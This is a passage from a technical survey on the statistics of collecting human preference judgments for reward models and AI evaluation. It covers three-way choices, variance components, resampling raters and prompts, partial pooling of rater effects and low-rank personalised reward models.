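Asking people to choose among three responses is another way around this limit. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows why two are not enough, using the example of a population in which half the people have exactly the opposite tastes to the other half. Choices between any two responses then split 50/50, however strong those tastes are.

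Suppose half the raters gain three points for each step from short to medium to long, and the other half lose three points per step. Any two of the three responses still tie, as they would if nobody cared about length. But when raters choose among all three at once, only about 5% pick the medium response, rather than the third who would if nobody cared about length. Asking each rater for a single three-way choice therefore reveals that tastes are divided.

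Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that one three-way choice per rater can identify the whole distribution of tastes, given unlimited raters. The theorem requires that each person's utility be a weighted sum of known features and that those features vary enough between responses. These conditions are much stronger than logistic choice alone, and a real reward model has thousands of features that nobody can name.

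An MIT-led team reached a related conclusion for a broader class of choice models. According to MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people’s preferences*, they proved that two-way comparisons cannot reveal whether people who like one option also tend to like another, but that rankings of three options can. Combining best-of-three choices with two-way comparisons can also reveal this.

The analysis has to keep each three-way answer together. Developers often break rankings into pairs and pool them, but Gölz and colleagues' lower bound for standard reward modelling still applies to the pooled pairs.

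### Is average utility the right target?

Shirali and colleagues defend average utility partly because its ranking of responses depends only on differences in utility, which are all that choices reveal. Adding ten points to the utility one group gets from every response would change neither the choices nor this ranking, but it could reverse the ranking under a rule that favours the response whose worst-off group does best. They prove that, under weak conditions, only rankings by weighted average utility are unaffected by such shifts.

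They also regard the choice of target as a social and political question. A policymaker might want to give disadvantaged groups more weight, and some people's preferences may not fit a utility function at all. Aiyer and Shao take no position on whether average utility is the right goal.

One judgment per rater is also not enough to identify the option most people prefer. If 60% of people value B 0.2 points more than A, and the other 40% value A two points more than B, about 62% of single judgments will favor A even though most people prefer B.

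Single judgments are enough if the goal is only to predict how often people will choose one response over another. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, treat these choice frequencies as the information that comparisons contain. A Bradley–Terry model can reproduce them only if the odds are consistent across pairs. In the three-response example above, the odds of responses 1 and 2 against response 3 imply that response 1 should beat response 2 about 55% of the time. It wins 49.8% of the time, so no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all three pairs.

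Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then finds the closest available fit, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. That is why showing response 3 slightly more often reversed the ranking. A model that predicts the outcome for each pair without first scoring each response could fit all three frequencies.

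## With a fixed budget, is it better to add raters, prompts or judgments per prompt?

Asking raters the same question again helps show how strongly they feel, but most collectors spend their budget on new raters or new prompts. With a budget for 6,000 judgments, a collector could have 60 people judge the same 100 prompts, or have 600 people judge ten prompts each from a pool of 1,000. Using more raters and prompts is much better for estimating an average over all prompts, but having 60 people judge each prompt is much better for estimating opinion on any one of them.

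### Three sources of variation

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, splits the variance of a set of judgments into parts called variance components. Suppose rater j gives the response to prompt p the score

y(j, p) = μ + a(j) + b(p) + e(j, p).

Here μ is the overall mean, a(j) is how generous rater j is in general, and b(p) is how far the average score on prompt p lies above or below the overall mean. e(j, p) covers everything else, including the rater's particular reaction to that prompt and momentary noise, which can be separated only if the same rater judges the same prompt more than once. The variances of a, b and e are σ²(rater), σ²(prompt) and σ²(rest).

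In a balanced design with n judgments, each of the R raters makes n/R of them and each of the P prompts receives n/P. The mean of all the judgments then differs from μ for three reasons:

1. Every rater has equal weight, so the raters contribute the average of R values of a(j), which has variance σ²(rater)/R.
2. Every prompt has equal weight too, so the prompts contribute σ²(prompt)/P.
3. Each judgment has its own value of e(j, p), so the rest contributes σ²(rest)/n.

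If the collector samples raters and prompts at random, the three parts are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

Var(mean) = σ²(rater)/R + σ²(prompt)/P + σ²(rest)/n.

The formula also works for choices between two models, with a judgment scored 1 if the rater picks model A and 0 if they pick model B. σ²(rater) then measures how much raters differ in their preference for A over B, since a rater's general severity cancels out.

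### Five ways to spend 6,000 judgments

Let the three variances be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, so that a single judgment has a total variance of 1. For 60 raters who all judge the same 100 prompts, the variance of the mean is

0.1/60 + 0.2/100 + 0.7/6,000 = 0.0038,

which gives a standard error of 0.062. The number of judgments hardly matters here, because the last term is only 3% of the total.

For a single prompt, the relevant variance is (σ²(rater) + σ²(rest))/m, where m is the number of people who judged it. The table compares five designs with 6,000 judgments each.

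| Raters | Prompts | Judgments per rater | Judgments per prompt | Standard error, mean over all prompts | Standard error, mean on one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 0.062 | 0.115 |
| 600 | 100 | 10 | 60 | 0.048 | 0.115 |
| 60 | 1,000 | 100 | 6 | 0.045 | 0.365 |
| 600 | 1,000 | 10 | 6 | 0.022 | 0.365 |
| 6,000 | 6,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.013 | 0.894 |

Having ten times as many raters or prompts alone reduces the error of the overall mean by about a quarter, while having ten times as many of both reduces it by almost two-thirds. But the designs with more prompts are worse for learning what people think about a particular prompt.

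Adding only raters soon stops helping. With 100 prompts, even an unlimited number of raters would leave a standard error of √(0.2/100), or 0.045, twice that of the design with 600 raters and 1,000 prompts. With 60 raters, the error would stay above 0.041 however many prompts were added. Westfall, Kenny and Judd showed in 2014 that psychology experiments have the same problem when people respond to a sample of stimuli, such as faces or words. If everyone sees the same stimuli, recruiting more people raises the chance of detecting a real effect only up to a limit, which may be low if there are few stimuli.

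The last row of the table has the most precise overall mean, but 6,000 raters are expensive to recruit. Suppose recruiting and training one rater costs as much as c judgments, and each prompt gets a single judgment. If each rater makes m judgments, the variance for a given budget is proportional to

(m + c) × (0.1 + 0.9/m),

which is smallest when m = √(9c). If a new rater costs as much as ten judgments, each should make nine or ten. If a new rater costs as much as 40, each should make 19.

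These variances are only an illustration, so a collector needs a pilot study to estimate the real ones. If the pilot allocates prompts at random, the covariance between one rater's judgments on two different prompts estimates σ²(rater), and the covariance between two raters' judgments on the same prompt estimates σ²(prompt). Subtracting both from the total variance leaves σ²(rest). If raters write their own prompts, no prompt has a second rater, so the collector cannot separate σ²(prompt) from σ²(rest).

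### Why error bars are often too narrow

Many analysts calculate the standard error as if all judgments were independent. In the examples above, that gives √(1/6,000), or 0.013, for every design. For the crossed design, the true standard error is almost five times as large, so a nominal 95% confidence interval would contain the true mean only about 32% of the time. With 600 raters and 1,000 prompts, the interval would contain it about 75% of the time.

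The gap can be much wider in large datasets with few raters. Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data has 169,352 comparisons by only 115 people. If everyone did an equal share, the variances above would give a standard error of about 0.03, the same as about 1,100 independent judgments would give.

Unequal workloads make this worse. If rater j makes a share s(j) of the judgments, R in the formula becomes 1/Σ s(j)². Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that 1% of voters on LM Arena cast 22% of the votes. With that split, 1,000 voters reduce the rater part of the variance no more than about 180 equally active voters would.

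### Resampling raters and prompts together

The bootstrap is a way to estimate a standard error by drawing new samples from the data itself. The following version allows for both raters and prompts, and the statistician Art Owen named it the pigeonhole bootstrap in 2007:

1. Draw as many raters as the dataset has, at random and with replacement, and count how often each comes up.
2. Do the same for prompts, separately.
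3. Give each judgment a weight equal to its rater's count times its prompt's count. If the rater came up twice and the prompt three times, the judgment counts six times.
4. Recalculate the result, such as a mean score or win rate, with these weights.
5. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error.

The method also works for incomplete matrices because empty cells stay empty. The next table shows roughly what different kinds of resampling would give for two of the designs above.

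| What the analyst resamples | 60 raters, 100 prompts | 600 raters, 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgments | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Raters only | 0.042 | 0.018 |
| Prompts only | 0.046 | 0.018 |
| Prompts, then judgments within each prompt | 0.047 | 0.022 |
| Raters and prompts together | 0.063 | 0.029 |
| True standard error | 0.062 | 0.022 |

Resampling raters and prompts together is the only method that doesn't understate the error in the crossed design. In the sparse design, it overstates the error by about 30% because it counts the σ²(rest) term three times. Resampling prompts and then judgments estimates the error almost exactly in the sparse design, but only because counting some of the noise twice happens to make up for ignoring the differences between raters.

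The resampling procedure should follow the design. For a fixed benchmark, where the goal is not to generalise to other prompts, the analyst should resample only the raters. If raters wrote their own prompts, the analyst should resample raters and keep all of each selected rater's prompts. In a batch design, the analyst should also resample the batches.

In their study of multi-level annotator modelling, Pandita and colleagues measured how much reusing raters across conversations affects significance tests. They simulated two AI models, one whose answers came from the same pool as the human judgments and one with 30% of its answers randomly altered, and tested whether they could tell the two apart. With 5,000 judgments from the fully crossed DICES-350 data, the p-value for accuracy (agreement with the most common human label) was 0.019 when they drew raters afresh for each conversation and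 0.045 when they kept the same raters.

Both values meet the usual 0.05 threshold, but the difference mattered more when only 20% of the answers were altered. Accuracy then reached significance at 25,000 judgments if the analysis ignored who the raters were, but not at any budget up to 50,000 if it accounted for them. For the F1 score, another measure of correct labelling, accounting for raters raised the necessary budget from 5,000 judgments to 50,000.

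On the Stanford toxicity data, with 30% of answers altered, the budget needed for accuracy rose from 500 judgments to 2,500 when Pandita and colleagues modelled the batches of comments that shared the same raters. They tested only a few budgets, and none between 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be much smaller or larger than fivefold.

Resampling can't correct a biased estimate. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) simulated AI judges that differed in how well they could tell good responses from bad ones. A standard Bradley–Terry model, which treats all judges alike, gave confidence intervals that missed the true scores too often. The misses became more frequent as the data grew, because the intervals shrank while the bias stayed the same.

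### Evidence for more judgments per item

Several studies of AI evaluation recommend far more than the usual three to five judgments per item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated human judgments with the same general statistics as real datasets, including the Stanford toxicity data. They compared two models, one that matched the human distribution perfectly and one that was slightly worse, and collected as many answers per item from each model as from the human raters.

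The main metric was mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean answer and the mean human judgment on each item. For a fixed total number of judgments, it was often better to use fewer items and collect as many as 100 judgments on each. With 1,000 items, a significant result required at least 25 judgments per item.

This doesn't contradict the variance formula, which is for a simple average, where errors on different items cancel out. Absolute errors can't cancel, because they are never negative. Suppose judgments on each item have a standard deviation of 1, and the worse model's answers are 0.3 too high on average. The table compares two ways to use 2,500 human judgments.

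| Items | Judgments per item | Average error, perfect model | Average error, worse model | Gap between the models, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 2.4 |
| 25 | 100 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 5.9 |

With five judgments per item, even the perfect model appears to make large errors, which hide most of the difference between the models. Adding items would make the estimate of the small 0.06 gap more precise, but would not widen the gap.

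By contrast, Homan and colleagues found that adding items helped more than adding judgments per item for a metric they call Wins, the share of items on which one model is closer than the other to the human mean. Their explanation is that small changes in the scores often leave the winner on an item unchanged. If one model's error rises from 0.10 to 0.11 and the other's stays at 0.12, the first still wins.

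*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to categories such as "toxic" and "not toxic". For every dataset tested, 1,000 judgments or fewer were enough on at least one metric, almost always with more than ten judgments per item. Other metrics may need many more, so this figure is optimistic for anyone who has already chosen a metric. Metrics that use the whole distribution of answers gained most from extra judgments.

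A single label per item hides much of this distribution. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of the same work, gives the example of two items that share the majority label "toxic", although the majority is much clearer for one of them. A study that compares only majority labels would treat the two items as identical.

### Evidence for spreading judgments out

Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, found that spreading judgments evenly was better than concentrating them. They used three datasets of conversations in which three people had labelled the emotion in each turn. Their models saw some of the labels on one turn and predicted how all three raters would label the next. The researchers either spread the available labels evenly over the turns or gave some turns all three labels and the others none. Even spreading gave better predictions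 in all 15 comparisons (five budgets for each dataset), and the difference was significant in 14.

The main reason is probably that their models had to make a prediction after every turn, including turns with no labels. In the simulations by Homan and colleagues, items without judgments simply weren't part of the test. The variances from the earlier example show why this matters. If an analyst combines k judgments on a prompt with the known average for all prompts, the expected squared error for that prompt is

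1 / (1/0.2 + k/0.8).

The average error on a prompt is 0.200 with no judgments, 0.160 with one, 0.133 with two and 0.114 with three. One judgment on every prompt therefore gives an average error of 0.160, compared with 0.171 for three judgments on a third of the prompts and none on the others.

Wen and colleagues also measured these diminishing returns directly, by predicting a rater's label from other people's labels on the same turn. The first label raised the typical probability their model gave to the correct answer by 79%, 78% and 20% in the three datasets, and the second raised it by a further 25%, 20% and 7%.

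Giving some items more labels than others can still work if the collector can predict which items need them. A policy that estimated the value of each extra label beat spreading labels evenly at all five budgets on two of the datasets. It did worse on the third, apparently because the information available beforehand was little help in predicting which turns needed more labels. Simpler rules, such as labelling the most uncertain turns first, were not reliably better than spreading labels evenly. Wen and colleagues warn that their results are specific to these datasets.

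According to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), Dorner and Hardt showed mathematically that, for some yes-or-no comparisons, labelling new items can be better than relabelling old ones if the budget is large enough. This agrees with the variance formula, where a new prompt reduces two of the three terms and another judgment on an old prompt may reduce only one.

A yes-or-no decision may need relatively few items. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test of whether an AI judge can replace a human rater. With three human judgments per item, AI judges that passed with 300 items usually passed with about 100. The exact value of the test statistic needed more items to stabilize, especially where people disagreed. Ranking several AI judges therefore takes more items than deciding whether a particular judge is good enough.

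Covering more items can also make some questions impossible to answer. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) checked whether the sources cited in AI-generated answers supported the claims. Each sentence could cite up to 20 passages, and the budget did not allow for checking them all, so they checked only the first passage cited in each sentence in order to cover more topics. They got results on 36 topics, but the data cannot show whether the later citations supported the claims.

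### Can there be too many judges?

In the variance formula, adding raters never makes the overall mean less precise, but Xu and colleagues found a case where adding judges could make a ranking worse. They had 18 AI judges make 36,000 comparisons between 45 language models, then repeated the analysis with fewer judges and fewer comparisons. Using more judges brought the ranking of models closer to the one from the full dataset when comparisons were plentiful, but could move it further away when they were scarce.

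Their method estimates a reliability for each judge:

P(judge k prefers model A to model B) = σ( γ(k) × (s(A) − s(B)) ).

Here s(A) and s(B) are the quality of the two models, and γ(k) is how sharply judge k distinguishes between them. If 16 judges share 800 comparisons equally, each γ(k) is estimated from 50 of them. With four judges, each γ(k) is estimated from 200. Xu and colleagues suggest that when each judge has few comparisons, these estimates become too noisy, and the noise carries over into the ranking.

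The evidence for this is limited. Using more judges lowered the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, but raised the ordinary correlation between scores. Each result was an average of only five repeats and was compared with the method's own result on the full data. The explanation applies only to methods that estimate something about each judge. With only a few judgments per rater, an analyst can avoid the problem by using a simple average, or reduce it by pulling each rater's estimate towards the average for all raters.

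### Remaining disagreements between the studies

The studies conflict mostly because they were trying to estimate different things, but the best number of judgments per item also varies between datasets for the same metric. In the resampling study by Pandita and colleagues, the best number for accuracy was one on the toxicity data, 40 on DICES and 100 on D3code. For Wins, it was four on the toxicity data and 100 on the other two. Homan and colleagues' advice to add items for Wins therefore doesn't hold everywhere. It also fails in the example with 2,500 judgments above, where the perfect model would win 54% of items with five judgments each and 88% with 100.

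Part of this difference may come from the datasets rather than the tasks. The toxicity data have only five judgments per comment, so drawing 100 judgments for one comment repeats the same five opinions. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES down to five raters, its results began to resemble those for the toxicity data. The low numbers of judgments per comment that seem best for toxicity may therefore be too low for a study that can recruit new raters.

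None of these experiments trained a reward model. Homan and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Lin, Mausam and Weld that recommends one label on each of many items for training data, but it long predates today's reward models. The same approach makes sense for a reward model that only has to learn average preferences, because the model can combine judgments from similar prompts. It makes less sense if the model also has to learn where people disagree, which takes several raters per prompt.

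## What can be learned about each rater from a handful of judgments?

An analyst can learn little about a rater from four or five judgments alone, but can improve the estimate for each rater by also using the other raters' judgments. This works fairly well for learning how people use a rating scale. The evidence that it works for learning what they like is much weaker, and the most careful test on real data showed no gain.

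### Partial pooling

Suppose an analyst wants to know how generous each rater is, measured by the average score they would give to responses of ordinary quality. The rater's own average is unbiased but noisy, while the population average is precise but ignores the rater. Partial pooling blends the two:

estimate = ω × (rater's own average) + (1 − ω) × (population average), where ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

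Here τ² is the variance of raters' true averages. V is the sampling variance of this rater's average, which is the noise variance of one score divided by the number of scores.

The weight ω is chosen to minimise the expected squared error of the blend, ω²V + (1 − ω)²τ². The first term comes from noise in the rater's own scores, and the second from pulling the rater towards everyone else. The sum is smallest when ωV = (1 − ω)τ², which gives ω = τ²/(V + τ²).

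*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) estimated a between-rater variance of about 116 and a noise standard deviation of 23.5 from PRISM's 0–100 scores. The table applies these values to two raters who both average 80 in a population that averages 60.

| | Rater with 3 scores | Rater with 30 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling variance V | 184 | 18 |
| Weight ω on the rater's own data | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Blended estimate | 67.7 | 77.3 |
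| Typical error of the rater's own average | 13.6 | 4.3 |
| Typical error of the population average | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Typical error of the blend | 8.4 | 4.0 |

A rater's own average is less useful than ignoring the rater when it is based on only three scores, but it is nearly as good as the blend when it is based on 30.

The analyst also has to estimate τ², for instance by subtracting the average V from the observed variance of raters' averages. This requires at least two scores from some raters.

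### Pooling on PRISM

Raj first trained a reward model on everyone's PRISM judgments, then converted its output r into a predicted score for each rater:

predicted score = α × r + β.

The offset β measures the rater's generosity, and the slope α measures how much the rater's scores change with quality. Raj estimated both for 1,394 raters with at least six scores each, shrank the estimates towards the population values, and used them to predict scores held out from the fitting.

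| Method | Typical error, out of 100 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| Separate fit for each rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Partial pooling | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Pooling beat separate fits for 77% of raters, though an error of 23 points is still large. The gain fell to 7.55% when Raj predicted each rater's later scores from earlier ones, and to 5.88% when Raj predicted scores for a conversation left out entirely. The 5.88% figure is the best guide to how the method would do on new conversations.

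Most of the improvement came from pooling the offsets, which alone cut the error by 7.46%. Pooling the slopes alone cut it by 0.74%. The offset gain appeared even when Raj scrambled the reward model's output, so it shows only that some people give higher scores than others.

None of this can change which response the model predicts a rater will prefer, as long as the rater's slope α is positive. If r(A) > r(B), then α × r(A) + β > α × r(B) + β. One rater had a slightly negative slope, but pairwise accuracy was 68.34% with or without pooling. The slope does change the gap between the two responses' scores, and so the predicted probability of each choice. The loss used to train Bradley–Terry models fell by 5.7% on held-out pairs, but it hardly changed for the typical pair, and a minority of unusual raters accounted for most of the gain.

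### Where pooling fails

On PRISM, with about three scores per rater, pooling did worse than using one slope and offset for everyone. It did better with five or more, while fitting each rater separately took 20 scores per rater to match the shared slope and offset. In theory, pooling should help on average even with three scores, as it does in the worked example. One possible reason it didn't is that the formula assumes every rater's scores are equally noisy.

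Pooling also increased the error for 28.1% of raters. Some people with ordinary standards will happen to give a few unusual scores, and the correction then moves them away from the average. People whose standards really are unusual are instead pulled too close to the average. If a rater's true average is 80 and they give only three scores, the blend will put them at 67.7 on average, more than 12 points too low. Raj recommends checking the effect on minority raters, because a group that contributes few scores per person will be pulled hardest towards the majority.

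The method's success also depended on the data and the underlying reward model. On PRISM and the PluriHarms harm ratings, it reduced errors with all three reward models tested. On MultiPref, whose raters use a five-point preference scale, the gain was 0.5%, although a formula that had predicted the gain accurately elsewhere gave 18%.

The worst failures came from a test on HelpSteer2, which does not identify its raters, so Raj treated its five rating criteria as if they were five people. With reward models trained to predict coherence, the method cut the coherence error by 42% for Phi-3-medium, but nearly tripled it for Llama-3-8B and more than doubled it for Yi-1.5-34B. The Llama and Yi models each predicted almost the same score for every response, which may be why the correction failed. This test is weak evidence about human raters, but it is a good reason to check any correction on held-out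 scores.

### Do demographics predict how people rate?

If people of the same age or country rated alike, a collector could use group averages instead of individual estimates. Raj tested this with six traits recorded in PRISM: age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. After correction for multiple tests, only gender was significantly linked to the offset, and it explained just 1.8% of the variance in offsets.

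The test covers how people use the scale, and demographics may predict opinions on particular subjects better than they predict this. In the Stanford toxicity data, for instance, LGBTQ+ raters were clearly more likely than others to call a comment toxic. But a person's demographic group is a poor substitute for even a few of their own scores when correcting for how generously they rate.

### Tastes as mixtures

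To predict that one person will choose A and another B, a model needs some account of their tastes. The usual approach assumes that everyone's tastes are mixtures of a few common dimensions. If rater i cares about dimension k by an amount w(i, k), and response j has an amount v(j, k) of it, the rater's utility for the response is

u(i, j) = w(i, 1) × v(j, 1) + … + w(i, r) × v(j, r).

The fitting procedure finds the r dimensions that best explain the choices, without the analyst naming them in advance. They might turn out to be things like brevity or warmth. The table of utilities has rank r, and filling in its empty cells is called low-rank completion.

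A table with d₁ raters and d₂ responses has d₁ × d₂ cells, but a rank-r table has only r(d₁ + d₂) − r² free numbers. For 1,000 raters, 10,000 responses and rank 5, that is about 55,000 unknowns instead of ten million.

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015) proved in *Preference Completion* that the number of comparisons needed grows almost in proportion to this count. Ignoring constants, each rater must make at least r(1 + d₂/d₁) comparisons, and that number times log²(d₁ + d₂) is enough. In the example, the lower bound is 55 comparisons per rater. With 100,000 raters it would be 5.5, because more people would share the comparisons needed to learn about the responses. It can never fall below r, since each rater has r weights of their own.

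*Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (Negahban, Oh and colleagues, 2017) proved a similar result that also covers items nobody compares directly. In its example, knowing someone's taste in cars can help predict their taste in phones, even if nobody ever chooses between a car and a phone. Preference data have the same structure, because raters compare only responses to the same prompt.

Both guarantees require a sampling rule that does not depend on raters' tastes, so they don't cover people who write their own prompts. Real datasets also have too few judgments per prompt. In MultiPref, a four-dimensional model that gives every response pair its own four numbers has 42,736 unknowns, more than the 41,844 judgments. The method cannot work in this form on PRISM, where each prompt has only one rater.

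Personal reward models get around this by calculating a response's numbers from its text. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) takes the 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model uses to represent a response and learns a few weighted sums of them, which serve as dimensions shared by all raters. Each rater has one weight per dimension, and a new rater's weights can be estimated from a few choices while everything else stays fixed.

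This lets the model handle new prompts, but the shared part still has many coefficients relative to the data. In their PRISM experiment, Bose and colleagues trained on 643 raters with an average of 3.84 examples each, or about 2,500 in total. Even a single dimension has 4,096 coefficients, so the result depends heavily on the existing reward model and on whatever penalties limit the coefficients.

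### When more raters add nothing

Low-rank models assume that each rater has only a few unknown parameters. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) proved in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* that without a restriction like this, even an unlimited number of raters may reveal nothing about what they have in common.

In the ideal-point model, responses are points in a space of d dimensions. Each rater has an ideal point u and prefers whichever response is closer to it. All raters measure distance in the same way, described by a matrix M that sets how much each dimension counts. The aim is to learn M.

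The theorem applies to responses in general position, which roughly means they do not line up in any special way. If each person makes d or fewer comparisons, every possible M fits the data equally well. This is true even with infinitely many people who say exactly how much closer one response is than the other.

To see why, write the difference in squared distance between responses x and x′ as

xᵀMx − x′ᵀMx′ + (x − x′)ᵀv, where v = −2Mu.

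Each rater has their own vector v, which contains d unknowns. If a rater makes d or fewer comparisons, their answers supply no more equations than unknowns, so an analyst can pick any M, even a wrong one, and find a v that reproduces all the answers. Each new rater adds answers but also a new v, so adding more such raters doesn't help the analyst determine M.

Suppose a rater prefers a short formal reply to a long casual one. Perhaps length matters most to everyone and this rater likes short replies, or perhaps formality matters most and this rater likes formal ones. Asking a different rater doesn't help, because their ideal is unknown too.

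The problem disappears if the responses fall into groups that each vary in only a few ways. If a group varies along s dimensions, a rater who compares responses only within that group effectively has s unknowns, because the rest of their ideal point doesn't affect those choices. Their first s comparisons may do no more than estimate those unknowns, but one more provides information about M. An analyst can learn M within each group and then combine the results.

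In simulations with ten dimensions and 80 groups that each varied along a single line, two comparisons per rater were enough to recover M fairly well. But the groups must cover the whole space, which takes at least 55 groups of this kind in ten dimensions and would take about 8.4 million in the 4,096 dimensions of a typical reward model.

Another solution is to restrict the ideal points themselves. *PAL* (2024) models each rater's ideal point as a weighted mix of a few shared prototypes, so each rater has only as many unknowns as there are prototypes.

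### Accuracy with more judgments per rater

Bose and colleagues reported that their model reached 71% accuracy on PRISM raters who were not in its training data, using about four examples from each. An ordinary pooled model reached 61% and PAL reached 59%. For a while this was the best evidence that a person's tastes can be learned from a few judgments.

The high accuracy was largely the result of a bug. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that the released code stored chosen responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so the model could tell them apart by their formatting. When they formatted both the same way, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model. Bose and colleagues confirmed in private correspondence that the bug had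 affected their published figures.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) also found little benefit on PRISM when they tested several methods on new raters. The pooled model got 60.2%, LoRe 59.7% and PAL 60.8%. Their own method, which allows for uncertainty about each rater's weights, got 61.6%. When they varied the number of judgments per new rater from one to nine, its lead over PAL was largest with one, at 1.9 points. A single judgment reveals very little about a person, so much of that lead probably comes from a better shared model.

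Two other studies measured accuracy with different numbers of judgments per rater. *P-GenRM* (2026) used Chatbot Arena conversations to test a model that infers a rater's preferences from earlier choices. Eldagla and colleagues used Community Alignment, the dataset from the 15,000-person survey project. They split each rater's weights into a shared part and a personal part, then learned the personal part for 60 new raters.

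| Judgments from the new rater | *P-GenRM*, accuracy | Eldagla and colleagues, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None, shared part only | – | 66.6% |
| 1 | 59.8% | – |
| 2 | 64.6% | – |
| 3 | 72.7% | – |
| 4 | 72.5% | – |
| 5 | – | 65.4% |
| 10 | – | 65.5% |
| 25 | – | 66.3% |
| 50 | – | 66.1% |

The columns' levels are not comparable, and their trends also differ. *P-GenRM* reports a gain of 13 points from one judgment to three, and no further gain after that. The model was trained separately for each number of judgments, so some of that gain may come from better training rather than better knowledge of the rater. In the other study, adding personal weights never helped, and with five judgments it seemed to do slight harm.

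Eldagla and colleagues also found no benefit from personal weights for raters in the training data, including 37 people with at least 250 judgments each. Dropping everyone's personal weights changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. So a shortage of judgments per rater does not fully explain the lack of benefit.

They then tested whether their method could detect personal tastes by dividing PRISM raters into two groups and planting opposite preferences in the data. With about 15 judgments per rater, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so strong, simple differences of this kind would have shown up if they were common. Weaker tastes, or tastes that change with the topic, could still have gone undetected. Inconsistent answers also limit what any method can achieve, and Ghafouri and colleagues found many in PRISM.

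Results on simulated raters look much better. On PersonalLLM, Lee and colleagues' method reached 95.1% for new raters with very diverse tastes, compared with 90.5% for the pooled model. But those raters were mixtures of ten reward models, so they fit the low-rank assumption by design.

### What happens to minority tastes

Suppose 95 of 100 raters care only about brevity and five care only about humour, and that the two qualities vary equally and independently across responses. The table of utilities then has two dimensions. The best one-dimensional model captures brevity perfectly but predicts that the five raters who care about humour are indifferent between all responses. It still explains 95% of the variation, so an analyst who checks only the overall fit could easily miss the error.

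*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) describes the same effect in recommender systems. When a minority's ratings of its favourite items are sparse or missing, the simplest way to complete the table can set those ratings to zero, and the system stops recommending the items. The theoretical guarantees for low-rank completion do not rule this out, because they limit the average error over all raters, and the error for a small group can be much larger.

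Restrictions on the weights can have a similar effect. LoRe does not allow negative weights, so with one dimension it has to rank every pair of responses the same way for everyone. On simulated raters with conflicting tastes, Eldagla and colleagues found that one-dimensional LoRe scored 51%, about the same as guessing. Their own model, which allows negative weights, scored 89% with one dimension, and LoRe matched it with two.

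Adding dimensions does not always help, because the model needs enough judgments to estimate them. If the five humour lovers give four judgments each, the model has only 20 judgments from which to estimate a taste for humour. With one dimension, LoRe nearly matched the original reward model on Community Alignment, but it fell behind as Eldagla and colleagues added more. It predicted 99.5% of the choices it was trained on but only 61% of new ones.

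Training a separate model for each person avoids imposing the majority's tastes. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) includes a user whose preferences matched the majority's choice only 33% of the time. A separate model preserved this user's preferences, while a shared model with personal adjustments did so only partly. But separate models need far more data per person than most collections provide.

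*PAFO* (2026) proposes a compromise in which developers train a model on data from all raters, then continue training a separate copy on each minority group. This requires knowing who belongs to which group, and the weak link between demographics and rating habits on PRISM suggests that the usual demographic categories may not be the right ones.

Average accuracy can also hide a benefit to a few people. If personal weights improved predictions by ten points for 2% of raters and did nothing for the rest, the average would rise by 0.2 points, about as much as Eldagla and colleagues' results varied between repeated runs. Identifying those raters and testing the predictions would require separate sets of judgments, which is hard with four or five judgments per rater.

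## How can missing judgments be filled in without overstating what is known?

Partial pooling gives the best single guess about each rater, but these guesses vary less than the raters' actual preferences do, so an analyst who counts strong preferences among them will find too few. The usual remedy is to fill in each missing judgment several times with random draws that reflect how uncertain it is.

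### Best guesses hide strong preferences

Suppose θ is how much more a rater values a concise response than a detailed one, and that it is normally distributed across raters with mean 0 and variance 1. If a strong preference means a θ above 1, then 15.9% of raters strongly prefer the concise response. An analyst cannot see θ but has a few scores from each rater, and the average of a rater's scores measures θ with an error variance of 1.

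| Value used for each rater | Variance across raters | Share above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True θ | 1 | 15.9% |
| Rater's own average | 2 | 24.0% |
| Best guess from partial pooling | 0.5 | 7.9% |
| Random draw from the rater's posterior distribution | 1 | 15.9% |

If the real differences between raters have a variance of 1 and the error in each rater's average also has a variance of 1, the averages have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, which overstates how much raters differ. Partial pooling gives each average a weight of 1 / (1 + 1), or one half, which moves it halfway to the overall mean. This divides the variance by four, to 0.5, which is less than the real variance of 1.

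A rater with an average of x could have many different values of θ. The posterior distribution shows how likely each value is, and here it is normal with mean x/2 and variance 0.5. A random draw from it restores the variance that the best guesses lack.

In a sample of 10,000 raters, about 1,590 would have a strong preference, but the best guesses would show only about 790. A larger sample would have the same problem. Collecting four times as many scores from each rater would help, but the best guesses would still put the share with a strong preference at 13.2%, and the raters' own averages would put it at 18.6%, compared with a true share of about 15.9%.

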